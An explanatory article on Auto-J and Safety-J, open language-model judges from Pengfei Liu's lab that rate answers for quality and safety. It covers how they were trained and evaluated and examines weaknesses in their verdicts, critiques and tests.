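# Auto-J and Safety-J: Pengfei Liu's language models for judging alignment and safety

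## How Auto-J and Safety-J were built

Auto-J and Safety-J are two open language models that judge the answers of other language models and explain each judgment in writing. Auto-J (2023) assesses how well an answer serves the person who asked, and Safety-J (2024) assesses whether an answer is safe. Both come from the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR), which Pengfei Liu leads at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. His staff page there lists him as an associate professor who works on natural language generation and evaluation. GAIR describes itself as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, in a joint effort with the university.

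Liu had worked on automatic evaluation for some years before Auto-J. He co-wrote BARTScore (2021) and GPTScore (2023), which use a pre-trained language model to score text. His GitHub profile, from his time as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also features ExplainaBoard, a tool for "interpretable evaluation". His team was still writing about evaluation in January 2026, when *科研创新*, the research-news page of the Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院), carried their article with a headline roughly meaning that evaluation never ends and that the limits of evaluation set the ceiling on intelligence.

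### Why the lab wanted an open judge

Researchers have long scored machine-written text by comparing it with a reference written by a person. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, and BLEU, the usual measure for translations, count how much wording the two texts share. This doesn't work when people ask a chatbot to brainstorm or draft an email, because there is no reference to compare with. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun et al., 2023), which introduced Auto-J, describes human judgment as the best alternative, but it is slow and expensive to collect.

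By 2023 many researchers were prompting a commercial model such as GPT-4 or Claude to judge answers instead of relying on human judges. The model's decisions agreed fairly well with human ones. But every call costs money, and the company can change the model, so repeating an evaluation months later may give a different result for the same answers. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines avoid the per-call fee and can keep the model fixed.

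Open judges already existed. PandaLM compared two answers and gave a brief reason for its choice; Shepherd wrote criticism of one answer at a time. Li and colleagues thought them too narrow, and set three aims for their own model:

- **Generality.** The judge should cope with the wide range of things people really ask for, without a reference answer.
- **Flexibility.** It should handle more than one form of evaluation. Developers who train a model on preferences need to know which of two answers is better, while those who assess a finished system often want a score for each answer alone.
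- **Interpretability.** It should explain its decisions, so that a person can check them and step in.

### What a judgment contains

A *language-model judge* is a language model that assesses another model's output. Auto-J and Safety-J are *fine-tuned judges*, which means the lab trained existing open models further on examples of judgments. The judge's decision is its *verdict*, and its written account of an answer's strengths and faults is its *critique*. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two answers to the same query and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a *single-response rating*, it receives one answer, writes a critique and gives a score, which for Auto-J runs from 1 to 10. A *reward model* also scores answers, but in its standard form it returns only a number. Developers use these scores to train another model to produce higher-scoring answers or to choose the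 best of several answers.

A case from the paper shows how these parts fit together. A user wants an email telling the family about flights booked for Thanksgiving, arriving on November 22 and leaving on the 30th. One model wrote an exuberant draft full of exclamation marks, with hints of surprises and a mention of an attached itinerary. Another wrote a plainer draft, with questions about whether to bring anything and whether meals are planned yet. The human label marks the plainer draft as better.

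Auto-J chose the plainer draft too. Its critique covers five factors (purpose, tone, body, personalization and richness of information) and repeatedly mentions the question about meals and activities, which it treats as a sign that the sender wants to take part in the family's plans. GPT-4 made the same choice. ChatGPT, PandaLM and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's LLaMA-2, from which Auto-J was made, all preferred the exuberant draft.

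The reasons are weaker than the verdict, though. Auto-J's critique describes the exuberant email as the more formal and serious of the two, which the email's text hardly supports. It also credits the plainer email with more detail "such as the arrival and departure dates", but both emails give the same dates, and the plainer one only adds the days of the week. Li and colleagues present the case as a success, which is true of the verdict, but the critique would mislead a reader about both the tone and the detail of the emails.

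### Auto-J

The team first sorted what people ask chatbots to do into 58 scenarios in eight groups, including summaries, exam questions, code, creative writing and general conversation. One scenario is a catch-all for everything else. They wrote 332 criteria for these scenarios by hand. A plan, for instance, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough, with a sensible structure and layout. It should also meet general criteria that many scenarios share, such as accuracy, harmlessness and good grammar.

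The queries and answers came from public preference datasets, in which people had compared two model-written answers and marked one as better or called a tie. The team kept only English examples and only the first turn of each conversation. They then trained a separate classifier to sort the queries into scenarios. They trained a rough version on about ten invented queries per scenario, ran it on real conversations, corrected up to 50 results per scenario by hand, and trained again. The final classifier was right on about 73% of its test queries, so a fair number of queries may have gone to the next step with criteria meant for a different kind of task.

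In that step, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was given the scenario's criteria and compared the two answers. The prompt told it to ignore criteria that did not suit the query and to think of further factors that separated the answers, which reduced the effect of a wrong scenario. For exam-type questions, GPT-4 worked out its own answer before judging, according to GAIR's code and data repository, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023). The team rewrote the output into one format, with the distinguishing factors first and the decision last.

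The team then ran the main quality check, discarding every example in which GPT-4's verdict contradicted the human label, which GPT-4 had not seen. They stopped at 100 examples per scenario, or earlier if the data ran out, and ended with 3,436 pairwise examples, of which only 246 are ties. About four fifths of the examples came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots and their votes between answers. The examples are spread very unevenly across scenarios. Planning and brainstorming reached the cap, while note summarization had two examples and code simplification had one.

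This filter has two consequences that matter for the later tests. It removed the cases where GPT-4 and people disagreed, which likely included many of the hard ones, so Auto-J trained on an easier sample than the original data. It also checked only the verdict, so if GPT-4 picked the right answer for a bad reason, the bad reason stayed in the training set. The muddled remarks about the Thanksgiving emails are the kind of fault this filter would miss.

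For single-response rating, the team drew 960 queries and answers from Chatbot Arena. When the prompt included the criteria, GPT-4 followed them too closely and missed things particular to the answer. So the team collected two critiques of each answer, one written with the criteria and one without, and had GPT-4 merge them and add a score.

A five-day trip plan for France shows what each version contributed. GPT-4 pointed out in both critiques that the plan had no fifth day. In the short critique it wrote without the criteria, it also objected to the long journey from Paris to the Côte d'Azur on day four. When given the criteria, it wrote a longer critique and complained that the plan lacked times, originality and a budget. The merged critique includes all of these points, and the plan got a 5.

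These 960 ratings come from GPT-4 alone and could not be checked against human labels, because Chatbot Arena holds votes between answers and no scores for single ones. The ratings are also harsh, with only 34 at 7 or higher. One likely cause is that the prompt for the two initial critiques told GPT-4 to list shortcomings and leave out strengths, so the final score followed a text made up mostly of complaints. Because high ratings are rare, a 5 from Auto-J is nearer the top of its working scale than the bottom.

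Li and colleagues first included the criteria in the training input, but the resulting models often just paraphrased them. They therefore removed the criteria from the input and left the judgments unchanged, which GPT-4 had written using the criteria. Auto-J sees only a query and one or two answers, so it has to learn the criteria from the example judgments. This also makes it easier to use, because users don't have to name a scenario or supply a list of criteria.

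The other choice dealt with *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The team added a copy of each pairwise example with the two answers swapped and the judgment changed to match. The preferred answer therefore comes first in one copy and second in the other, so position does not predict the judgment. Since this doubled the pairwise data, they also duplicated the single-response examples to keep the balance.

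The base model was LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Training took five passes through the data on eight A100 GPUs, and the loss was computed only on the text of the judgment, not on the query or the answers. The same model does both jobs, depending on how the prompt is worded.

The lab still relied on a commercial model, since GPT-4 wrote every judgment from which Auto-J learned, but it had to pay for those judgments only once. A sample record in GAIR's repository lists the cost of a single GPT-4 critique as 0.0473, presumably in dollars, and each single-response example needed three calls. Once trained, the judge runs without further fees, and nobody can alter it from outside. The lab released the model along with its training data, criteria and scenario classifier. In December 2023 it added a smaller version with 6 billion parameters, trained on the same data in English and in a machine translation into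 Chinese. That version sometimes inserts English words into a Chinese critique and is weak at arithmetic.

### Safety-J

Safety was only a small part of Auto-J. Harmlessness was one of several general criteria, and 158 of the 3,436 pairwise examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. An answer that explains how to do something terrible can also be clear, thorough and well organized. A *safety judge* has the narrower task of reading a query and an answer and labeling the answer safe or unsafe.

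Tools for judging safety also existed, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, but they gave a label without reasons. In *SAFETY-J*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out to add reasons in English and Chinese. The first author is Yixiu Liu, and Pengfei Liu is the last. Several authors also worked at Huawei. ShieldLM, a safety judge from another group that appeared at about the same time, also explains its verdicts, and the Safety-J team modelled some of their prompts on it.

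Their training set has 19,030 pairs of a query and an answer:

| Source | Language | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, a safety dataset | English | 7,667 |
| CValues-Comparison, a dataset on the values of Chinese models | Chinese | 5,000 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | English | 1,000 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | Chinese | 1,000 |
| New pairs written by Qwen and ChatGPT | Chinese | 4,363 |

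The team included the Alpaca pairs so that the data would also cover ordinary requests. The new pairs fill gaps in the public data, especially on political topics. The team made them by giving ChatGPT or one of Alibaba's Qwen models a written rule and a sample exchange, and asking for similar but clearly different exchanges. The rule in the published prompt is a legal provision against using religion to endanger national security, split the country or disturb public order. In the sample exchange, one speaker asks whether extremist indoctrination interferes with believers' freedom of choice, and the other defends the indoctrination as care for their souls.

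Most people would call that reply unsafe. But "unsafe" in this part of the data partly means "against the rules the team worked from", so a judge trained on it will probably adopt some of one legal system's standards for what is dangerous. This matters for anyone who wants to use Safety-J on political questions elsewhere.

Three human experts assigned or checked the labels. They disagreed on about 13% of the pairs, and the majority decided those labels. This rate gives some idea of how much agreement to expect from any judge on this material.

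Llama3-70B wrote the English critiques and Qwen-72B-Chat wrote the Chinese ones. Unlike in Auto-J's method, the team's prompts stated whether the answer was safe or unsafe and instructed the model to write an analysis that fit that label. The team then dropped about 3% of the samples because the critique contradicted the label or broke the required format.

Each method has a drawback. Auto-J's lost every example in which GPT-4 failed to reach the human verdict without help. Safety-J's keeps these hard examples, which a safety judge badly needs, but a model that is given the label will argue for it even when the label is wrong or reasonable people would disagree. The check for contradictions cannot catch this, because an argument for a wrong label can still be consistent.

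The team produced two sets of critiques for the same pairs. For one set, the model writing the critiques had only the instructions. For the other, it also had an example annotated by an expert and a request for as much detail as possible. In the example, someone asks whether they can store a large quantity of fireworks at home. The reply says yes, provided they follow the regulations, keep the fireworks away from children and anything flammable, and ask the fire department if in doubt. The expert credits these cautions but still judges the reply unsafe, because it never mentions that storing a *large* quantity at home may be illegal and is dangerous in itself. The example is well chosen because the reply sounds responsible and a quick reader would let it pass.

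Safety-J was built on InternLM2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both languages well. The first version, M1, was trained on the plainer critiques, and the second, M2, on the more detailed ones. Safety-J assesses a single query and answer, and cannot yet assess a longer conversation.

Safety-J gives its label first and then its critique. Liu and colleagues chose this order because the reverse gave less accurate verdicts in early trials. Auto-J writes its critique first and ends with the decision or score. Because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, Auto-J's verdict can draw on its critique, while Safety-J's critique can only justify a verdict already given. Training on critiques may still have improved Safety-J's verdicts.

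Starting from M1 and M2, the team then trained three more versions, M3 to M5, with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred of two texts. They chose the preferred critiques using an automatic score based on MetaCritique, the lab's method for grading critiques.

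## The lab's tests of the verdicts

### Choosing between two answers

The main test of Auto-J measured how often it made the same choice as a person. Li and colleagues assembled 1,392 pairs of answers, 24 for each of their 58 scenarios, with a human label on every pair. They drew on the public datasets they had used for training, leaving out the pairs already used. When a scenario had too few pairs left, they took queries from shared ChatGPT conversations or from examples they had invented, collected answers from two randomly chosen chatbots, and labelled the pairs themselves.

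Auto-J judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. A case counted as a success only if both verdicts matched the human label. Auto-J succeeded in 55.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 62.3%. LLaMA-2-chat-70B, more than five times the size of Auto-J, succeeded in 46.1%, and ChatGPT in 42.7%.

Auto-J's score of 55% is well above chance, which is about 11% on this test. There are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), so a judge that guesses at random is right one time in three. To score, it has to be right in both orders, which happens one time in nine. A judge that always picks the answer shown first would score zero, because its choice changes when the answers swap places. One that always declares a tie would score 26.8%, because 373 of the pairs are ties. The 13-billion-parameter chat model from which the team made Auto-J scored 29.8%, only slightly more than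 that. The training nearly doubled the model's score.

The double judging also shows how steady each judge is. Auto-J gave the same verdict in both orders 83.4% of the time, close to GPT-4's 85.9% and far above the rest. Dividing the agreement rate by this consistency rate gives the share of a judge's steady verdicts that matched the human label:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement rate | Share of steady verdicts that match the label |
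|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.9% | 62.3% | 73% |
| Auto-J | 83.4% | 55.0% | 66% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 69.9% | 46.1% | 66% |
| Claude-2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62.4% | 42.7% | 68% |

When ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right slightly more often than Auto-J. Auto-J's lead over every judge in the table except GPT-4 therefore comes from its consistency, which is probably the result of training on each pair in both orders. The lead still matters, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes gives no usable verdict on that pair. The pairs on which ChatGPT wavered were also probably harder than average, so Auto-J's 66% covers more difficult material. But the comparison suggests that the training improved Auto-J's resistance to position bias more than its ability to tell which answer is better.

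Auto-J did best on functional writing, such as job applications and recipes (61.7%), and on creative writing (59.7%). It slightly outscored GPT-4 on general communication, 55.2% to 52.4%. It was weakest on exam questions, at 38.9%, and trailed GPT-4 by more than 20 points on code. Judging either often requires working out whether an answer is correct, which is hard for a small model. Li and colleagues write that Auto-J beat every judge except GPT-4 in every group of scenarios, but ChatGPT scored higher on exam questions, at 40.3%, a difference of one pair out of 72.

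Ties are another likely source of errors. They make up 27% of the test pairs but only 7% of the pairs Auto-J trained on, so it had few examples to learn from.

### Ratings and rankings

Li and colleagues tested Auto-J's ratings of single answers by using them to pick the best answer from a batch. Two small chatbots, LLaMA-2-chat-7B and Vicuna-7B, each wrote 32 answers to each of 116 queries. GPT-4 then graded the answer that Auto-J rated highest for each chatbot and query. Auto-J's picks averaged 8.34 for LLaMA-2 and 7.97 for Vicuna, compared with 8.25 and 7.66 for the picks of a reward model from the Open-Assistant project.

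These gaps are small, and the Open-Assistant model was slightly ahead, at 7.51 against 7.49, when there were eight Vicuna answers to choose from. Eight was the smallest batch, so the results don't show how much better a selected answer is than a random one.

The team then compared ratings on the 1,993 answers that GPT-4 had graded. Auto-J's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 that they are unrelated. The next best judge, WizardLM-13B, reached 0.41, and ChatGPT only 0.06. One judge or another had already selected each of these answers, so most were probably decent, and a high correlation is harder to reach when answers differ little in quality.

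Li and colleagues compared Auto-J's ratings with AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often GPT-4 prefers their answers to those of an older OpenAI model. They had Auto-J rate the answers of 53 open models and ranked the models by their average rating. The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.96 or 0.97, depending on the formula.

A judge can do this well on whole models while doing only moderately well on single answers, because errors on single answers tend to cancel out in an average. The models also varied widely, from one that won 22% of its comparisons to one that won 96%. Auto-J's averages covered a much narrower range, from 4.3 to 5.7. Its largest upward error was placing LLaMA-2-chat-13B, the model it was made from, 10th instead of 17th. It also ranked the 7-billion-parameter version six places higher than GPT-4 did. This could be a bias toward its own family,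 but it may just be noise, because Auto-J gave the 70-billion-parameter version the same rank as GPT-4 did and also moved an unrelated model up six places.

All three of these tests are circular. GPT-4 wrote the judgments used to train Auto-J, and it also graded the selected answers, supplied the ratings for the correlation and decided the AlpacaEval ranking. The results therefore measure how well Auto-J imitates GPT-4. If GPT-4 rated long answers too highly, Auto-J could have learned the same bias and scored higher for it. On the pairwise test, GPT-4 matched the human labels in only 62.3% of cases, so agreeing with GPT-4 is a poor substitute for agreeing with people.

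One of the team's own experiments supports this reading. They trained a standard reward model on Auto-J's pairwise examples alone. It did about as well as Auto-J at picking from 32 answers (8.42 for LLaMA-2 and 7.94 for Vicuna) and agreed with people in 54.5% of the pairwise cases, but its correlation with GPT-4's ratings was 0.39, against Auto-J's 0.57. Unlike the reward model, Auto-J had also trained on 960 ratings by GPT-4. Its higher correlation probably comes from having learned how GPT-4 assigns scores, since Auto-J wasn't clearly better at choosing answers.

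Imitating GPT-4's verdicts is still useful to someone who would otherwise pay to have GPT-4 rank models. But only the pairwise test shows how closely Auto-J's verdicts match human judgment.

### Safe or unsafe

Safety-J labels each answer safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested it on five sets of queries and answers that people had already labeled. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge labeled correctly. Most of the sets split fairly evenly between safe and unsafe, so guessing would score about 50% on those.

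| Test set | Pairs | Safety-J (7B) | ShieldLM 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| DiaSafety | 1,094 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 56.1 |
| Jade | 2,000 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Flames | 300 | 74.0 | 63.7 | 71.6 |
| WildSafety | 860 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| **Average** | | **84.1** | **78.8** | **77.6** |
| **Average without WildSafety** | | **82.1** | **78.9** | **77.0** |

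Safety-J has the highest average score, well above the 71.8% of the model the team built it on. But much of its lead comes from WildSafety, a test set the lab made itself. Without WildSafety, its lead over ShieldLM 14B falls from 5.3 points to 3.2. To make the set, the team picked 860 risky-looking queries from everyday conversations with ChatGPT, had a Qwen model answer them, and had two experts label the results in much the same way as the training data. Safety-J, unlike the other judges, had therefore already learned from labels that followed similar conventions.

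Most of Safety-J's remaining lead over ShieldLM 14B comes from Flames, a set of Chinese queries designed to provoke bad answers. A plain average of the four sets gives the 300 pairs in Flames as much weight as the 3,021 in BeaverTails. If every pair counts equally, the lead is only about 1.4 points.

The test sets also differ in who labelled them. For Jade and Flames, the team took only the queries from existing sets. Qwen models wrote the answers, and human experts labelled them for the study. BeaverTails and DiaSafety came with their creators' labels, and on both, Safety-J and ShieldLM 14B score almost the same. BeaverTails also supplied 7,667 of Safety-J's training pairs, so a good score there shows little about how it handles unfamiliar material. DiaSafety, a collection of replies to mostly Reddit posts, is the only test with both independent labels and a source outside the training data.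 Safety-J scored 71.4% on it, against 71.6% for ShieldLM 14B and 67.9% for the ShieldLM model of its own size.

Safety-J matches ShieldLM 14B, a judge twice its size, on independently labelled test sets, and clearly beats GPT-4o on DiaSafety. The evidence that it is better than ShieldLM 14B comes mainly from test sets that the lab labelled itself.

### Custom rules

A company may have its own rules about what a chatbot can say. Liu and colleagues tested whether Safety-J could apply such rules. They took 100 rules from a dataset called OPO and had experts write one query, answer and label for each. Safety-J got 59 of the 100 labels right without seeing the rules and 88 with the relevant rule in each prompt. ShieldLM 7B rose from 56 to 69 and ShieldLM 14B from 50 to 57.

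This is a large gain, though Safety-J had an advantage because the team had also used OPO rules to generate the 4,363 extra Chinese pairs in the model's training data. Its low score without the rules suggests that it had not simply memorized them.

The test also gave Safety-J only the relevant rule, whereas a judge applying a real policy has to find that rule among many. A judge might also lean towards calling an answer unsafe just because the prompt contains a rule, without checking whether the answer breaks it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, devised a stricter check for this. They took answers that broke a rule in a long list, removed only that rule and asked for a new verdict. The verdict should have changed to safe, because the answer no longer broke any rule.

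DynaGuard-8B, a judge built to apply rules from its prompt, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The verdicts of a judge built for custom rules can therefore still depend little on which rules are in force. Liu and colleagues report no such check for Safety-J, so its 88% shows that the right rule helps, but not that Safety-J would ignore a rule that doesn't apply.

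### Do critiques improve the verdicts?

Auto-J and Safety-J both generate explanations for their verdicts. The lab tested whether requiring an explanation improves the verdicts of each model.

Li and colleagues trained a variant of Auto-J on the same pairwise examples, but with only the final decisions and no critiques. It agreed with people in 55.0% of cases. The full Auto-J scored 54.8% in the discussion of this experiment and 55.0% in the main results, so either way the critiques made no difference. Li and colleagues see this as a good result because Auto-J can provide critiques without losing accuracy. But Auto-J writes its critique before its decision, so the critique could have improved the decision, and there is no sign that it did.

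Safety-J gives its label first. Liu and colleagues compared its first version, M1, with variants that they trained without critiques or with the critique ahead of the label. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Test set | M1 accuracy | No critiques | Critique before label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| DiaSafety | 70.1 | −3.4 | −6.2 |
| Jade | 98.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
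| Flames | 68.0 | −3.7 | −1.7 |
| WildSafety | 92.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

Removing the critiques lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.7 points. A second variant without critiques, which also went through preference training, had almost the same drops. The drops are modest, and on Flames 3.7 points is only 11 answers, but accuracy fell on all five sets. The later rounds of preference training, which rewarded better critiques, also raised accuracy on Flames from 68.0% to 74.0% and on DiaSafety from 70.1% to 71.4%. Accuracy on the other three sets hardly changed.

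Safety-J writes its critique after the label, so the critique cannot have produced the label, and any benefit to labeling must come from training. Learning to explain what makes an answer dangerous seems to help the model label answers too. Even a convincing critique that identifies a real danger doesn't prove that Safety-J reached its verdict for the reasons it gives.

Critique-first training did badly on DiaSafety, but it beat training without critiques on BeaverTails, Flames and WildSafety. The case for putting the label first is therefore weaker than the DiaSafety result alone would indicate. Liu and colleagues suggest that putting the label first helps the model focus on crucial information, but they did not test this explanation.

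Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien at NVIDIA later studied the same question in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), training safety judges from the same base model and dataset. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. On standard safety tests, a judge trained only on labels scored 0.832, and one that reasoned first scored 0.841. A third judge, trained with reasoning for half of the examples and only labels for the rest, scored 0.846 when it reasoned first and 0.847 when it answered at once. This fits the Safety-J result that explanations in the training data can help even when the judge writes nothing before its verdict.

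*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group based mainly in Singapore, reported a much larger benefit from reasoning. Its judge writes several steps of reasoning before giving a label. GPT-4o, given the correct labels, wrote the reasoning for about 127,000 training examples. Compared with training on labels alone, reasoning raised the average F1 score from 74.7 to 81.0 for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 67.5 to 83.3 for one with 8 billion. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query instead of 17 and took more than twice as long.

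But the label-only models in this comparison look unusually weak. Larger ones scored lower, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on labels from only one of the four source datasets scored 78.9. Compared with that model, the gain from reasoning is about 4 points instead of 16.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, repeated the comparison on GuardReasoner's own training data, removing only the reasoning. With the same 1-billion-parameter base model and three runs of each version, the scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had the reasoning judge regenerate its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. This suggests that even when a judge reasons first, its verdict is usually determined before it starts writing. The order of the text alone therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning affected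 the verdict.

Reasoning first can also do harm that doesn't show in an average score. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how many unsafe cases a judge catches if it may wrongly flag only 1% of safe ones, a realistic limit for a service whose users are mostly harmless. A safety judge they trained on GuardReasoner's data caught 40.0% when it answered at once but only 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning had pushed its confidence to extremes. In one example, a different model initially gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. Once a judge is nearly certain of its mistakes, a stricter threshold can no longer filter them out. Safety-J's accuracy figures don't cover this kind of use, but giving its label first at least avoids this problem.

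The case for reasoning before labeling is strongest when a judge has to apply unfamiliar rules. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning raised scores from 0.845 to 0.878 on tests with custom policies, a larger gain than on standard tests. Na expects reasoning to help where a policy takes several steps to apply. Safety-J gives its label before its reasoning, and this order is most likely to reduce its accuracy when it has to apply a custom rule.

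## Tests of the written critiques

A correct verdict can come with a poor explanation, as Auto-J's remarks about the Thanksgiving emails show. The lab therefore tested the critiques separately from the verdicts. It first asked which of two critiques was better, and later counted how many of a critique's statements were true.

### Auto-J's critiques against other models'

Li and colleagues took 232 answers, four for each of their 58 scenarios. They used the less preferred answer from each pair, so that most had something to criticize. Auto-J and six other models then wrote critiques pointing out each answer's shortcomings. GPT-4 and four graduate students separately compared Auto-J's critiques with each rival's, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The table gives Auto-J's wins, ties and losses:

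| Rival | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by students |
|---|---|---|
| SelFee, a model trained to write feedback | 218 / 1 / 13 | 182 / 28 / 22 |
| Vicuna-13B | 180 / 1 / 51 | 160 / 48 / 24 |
| WizardLM-13B | 187 / 7 / 38 | 130 / 74 / 28 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 196 / 2 / 34 | 114 / 80 / 38 |
| ChatGPT | 171 / 5 / 56 | 117 / 72 / 43 |
| GPT-4 | 126 / 2 / 104 | 107 / 41 / 84 |

Auto-J came out ahead of every rival, both when GPT-4 judged and when the students did. The rivals included GPT-4 itself, which had written all of Auto-J's training critiques. But the students saw much less difference between the critiques. In the comparison with LLaMA-2-chat-13B, Auto-J's base model, they called 80 ties and GPT-4 called two. Li and colleagues suggest that the clear structure of Auto-J's critiques may have led GPT-4 to pay less attention to the content, while the students read more carefully.

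The students preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's by 107 to 84, but this is only weak evidence that Auto-J's are better. If the two models wrote equally good critiques, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. The lead also comes entirely from functional writing and general communication, where Auto-J won 62 comparisons and lost 17. On all other tasks combined, the students preferred GPT-4's critiques by 67 to 45.

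GPT-4's verdicts also differed from the students' on where Auto-J was strong. On functional writing, GPT-4 picked its own critiques over Auto-J's by 22 to 17, while the students picked Auto-J's by 27 to 7. On creative writing, GPT-4 more often picked Auto-J's critiques and the students more often picked GPT-4's.

Another weakness of preference tests is that a critique can win while making false claims. In one comparison that Li and colleagues list as a win for Auto-J, a user asks how to grill salmon. The answer recommends medium-high heat, 5 to 7 minutes on the skin side until the fish flakes easily with a fork, and 3 to 4 minutes on the other side. Auto-J's critique gives "the absence of specific temperatures or cooking times" as a main shortcoming, then quotes the cooking times. It also says the answer doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done. GPT-4's much shorter critique correctly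 says that it does.

### Scoring a critique statement by statement

Three months after Auto-J, the lab introduced a method that would catch such errors. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, call it MetaCritique. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the question and the model's answer, then writes an answer and a critique of its own. These serve as references.
2. GPT-4 splits both the critique being tested and the reference critique into *atomic information units* (AIUs), the smallest statements that can be checked by themselves.
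3. GPT-4 checks whether each AIU in the tested critique is factual, with the reference answer to help. It then checks whether the tested critique states or implies each AIU in the reference critique. It gives its reasoning before each decision.

*Precision* (P) is the share of the tested critique's AIUs that are factual. *Recall* (R) is the share of the reference critique's AIUs that the tested critique covers. The overall score combines the two:

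F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a critique contains eight AIUs, six of them factual, and covers four of the seven AIUs in the reference. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 4/7 ≈ 0.57, and its F1 is about 0.65. When precision and recall differ widely, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. A critique that makes one true remark and covers one of the seven reference AIUs has perfect precision, but its F1 is only 0.25.

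Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions with flawed answers, covering question answering, reasoning, summaries and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). Each answer had one critique by a person and two by models. Two postgraduate students labelled the AIUs in place of GPT-4, and a third checked their work. The team used these labels to calculate an F1 score for every critique.

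MetaCritique's scores correlated with the human-labelled scores at 0.84 for critiques by people and 0.89 for critiques by models. When GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. A version of MetaCritique that used open models to do the checking reached 0.73 and 0.71, so the method improved accuracy more than the choice of model did.

These correlations show that GPT-4 labels AIUs much as people do, but not that F1 is a good measure of a critique. The students labelled AIUs that GPT-4 had extracted, and judged coverage against critiques that GPT-4 had written. If a reference critique left out the answer's worst fault, the human-labelled score didn't account for it either. The comparison with the plain rating also favours MetaCritique, because the target was an F1 score and only MetaCritique was designed to calculate one.

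Two further checks add a little support. Human raters gave GPT-4's reference answers and critiques an average of about 6.5 out of 7. The team also had GPT-4 revise the flawed answers using either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring critique, and both GPT-4 and human judges more often preferred the revision made with the higher-scoring one. This is better evidence for F1 than the correlations are, because the judges compared the revised answers rather than counting AIUs.

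### Where Auto-J ranks

Sun and colleagues then used MetaCritique to rank several sources of critiques. UltraCM is another open model trained to write critiques. The F1 column shows the average of the individual critiques' F1 scores, so it differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the other two columns.

| Source of critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
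| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

Auto-J ranked first because it covered the most points, but nearly a quarter of its statements were false, compared with about a sixth of those written by people. Sun and colleagues conclude that open critique models need to be more factual.

The human critiques ranked low more because they were short than because they were poor. They averaged 3.3 AIUs, against 7.0 in the references and 8.1 in the model critiques used to test the method. A critique that names only the mistake that ruins an answer will miss most of the reference's points. Every AIU also counts equally, so pointing out a fatal error earns no more credit than suggesting more detail. Someone who wants a quick and reliable diagnosis might reasonably prefer the human critiques.

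Sun and colleagues warn that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, because no reference critique can list all the good ways to improve a story. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar problem with critiques of photographs. Similarity to reference comments from an online photography forum was a poor measure of quality, and a single language-model judge was not a reliable substitute. The problem matters for Auto-J because many of its scenarios are open-ended, while the tasks in Sun and colleagues' test mostly have right and wrong answers.

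Auto-J ranked much lower on an outside benchmark. In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on nine tasks, including translation, chat, harmful requests, mathematics and code. None of these researchers worked on Auto-J, though several belong to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Auto-J paper lists among Pengfei Liu's affiliations. GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques and human annotators corrected them. GPT-4 then scored each model's critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human scores when the references were provided, compared with 0.47 without them.

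Auto-J's critiques of single answers averaged 4.21, compared with 3.70 for LLaMA-2-chat-13B, so the training helped. Auto-J also scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-chat (4.12), but lower than GPT-3.5 (5.21) and GPT-4 (7.84). It did better when comparing two answers, scoring 4.63, while LLaMA-2-chat-13B scored 3.32 and GPT-3.5 scored 4.92.

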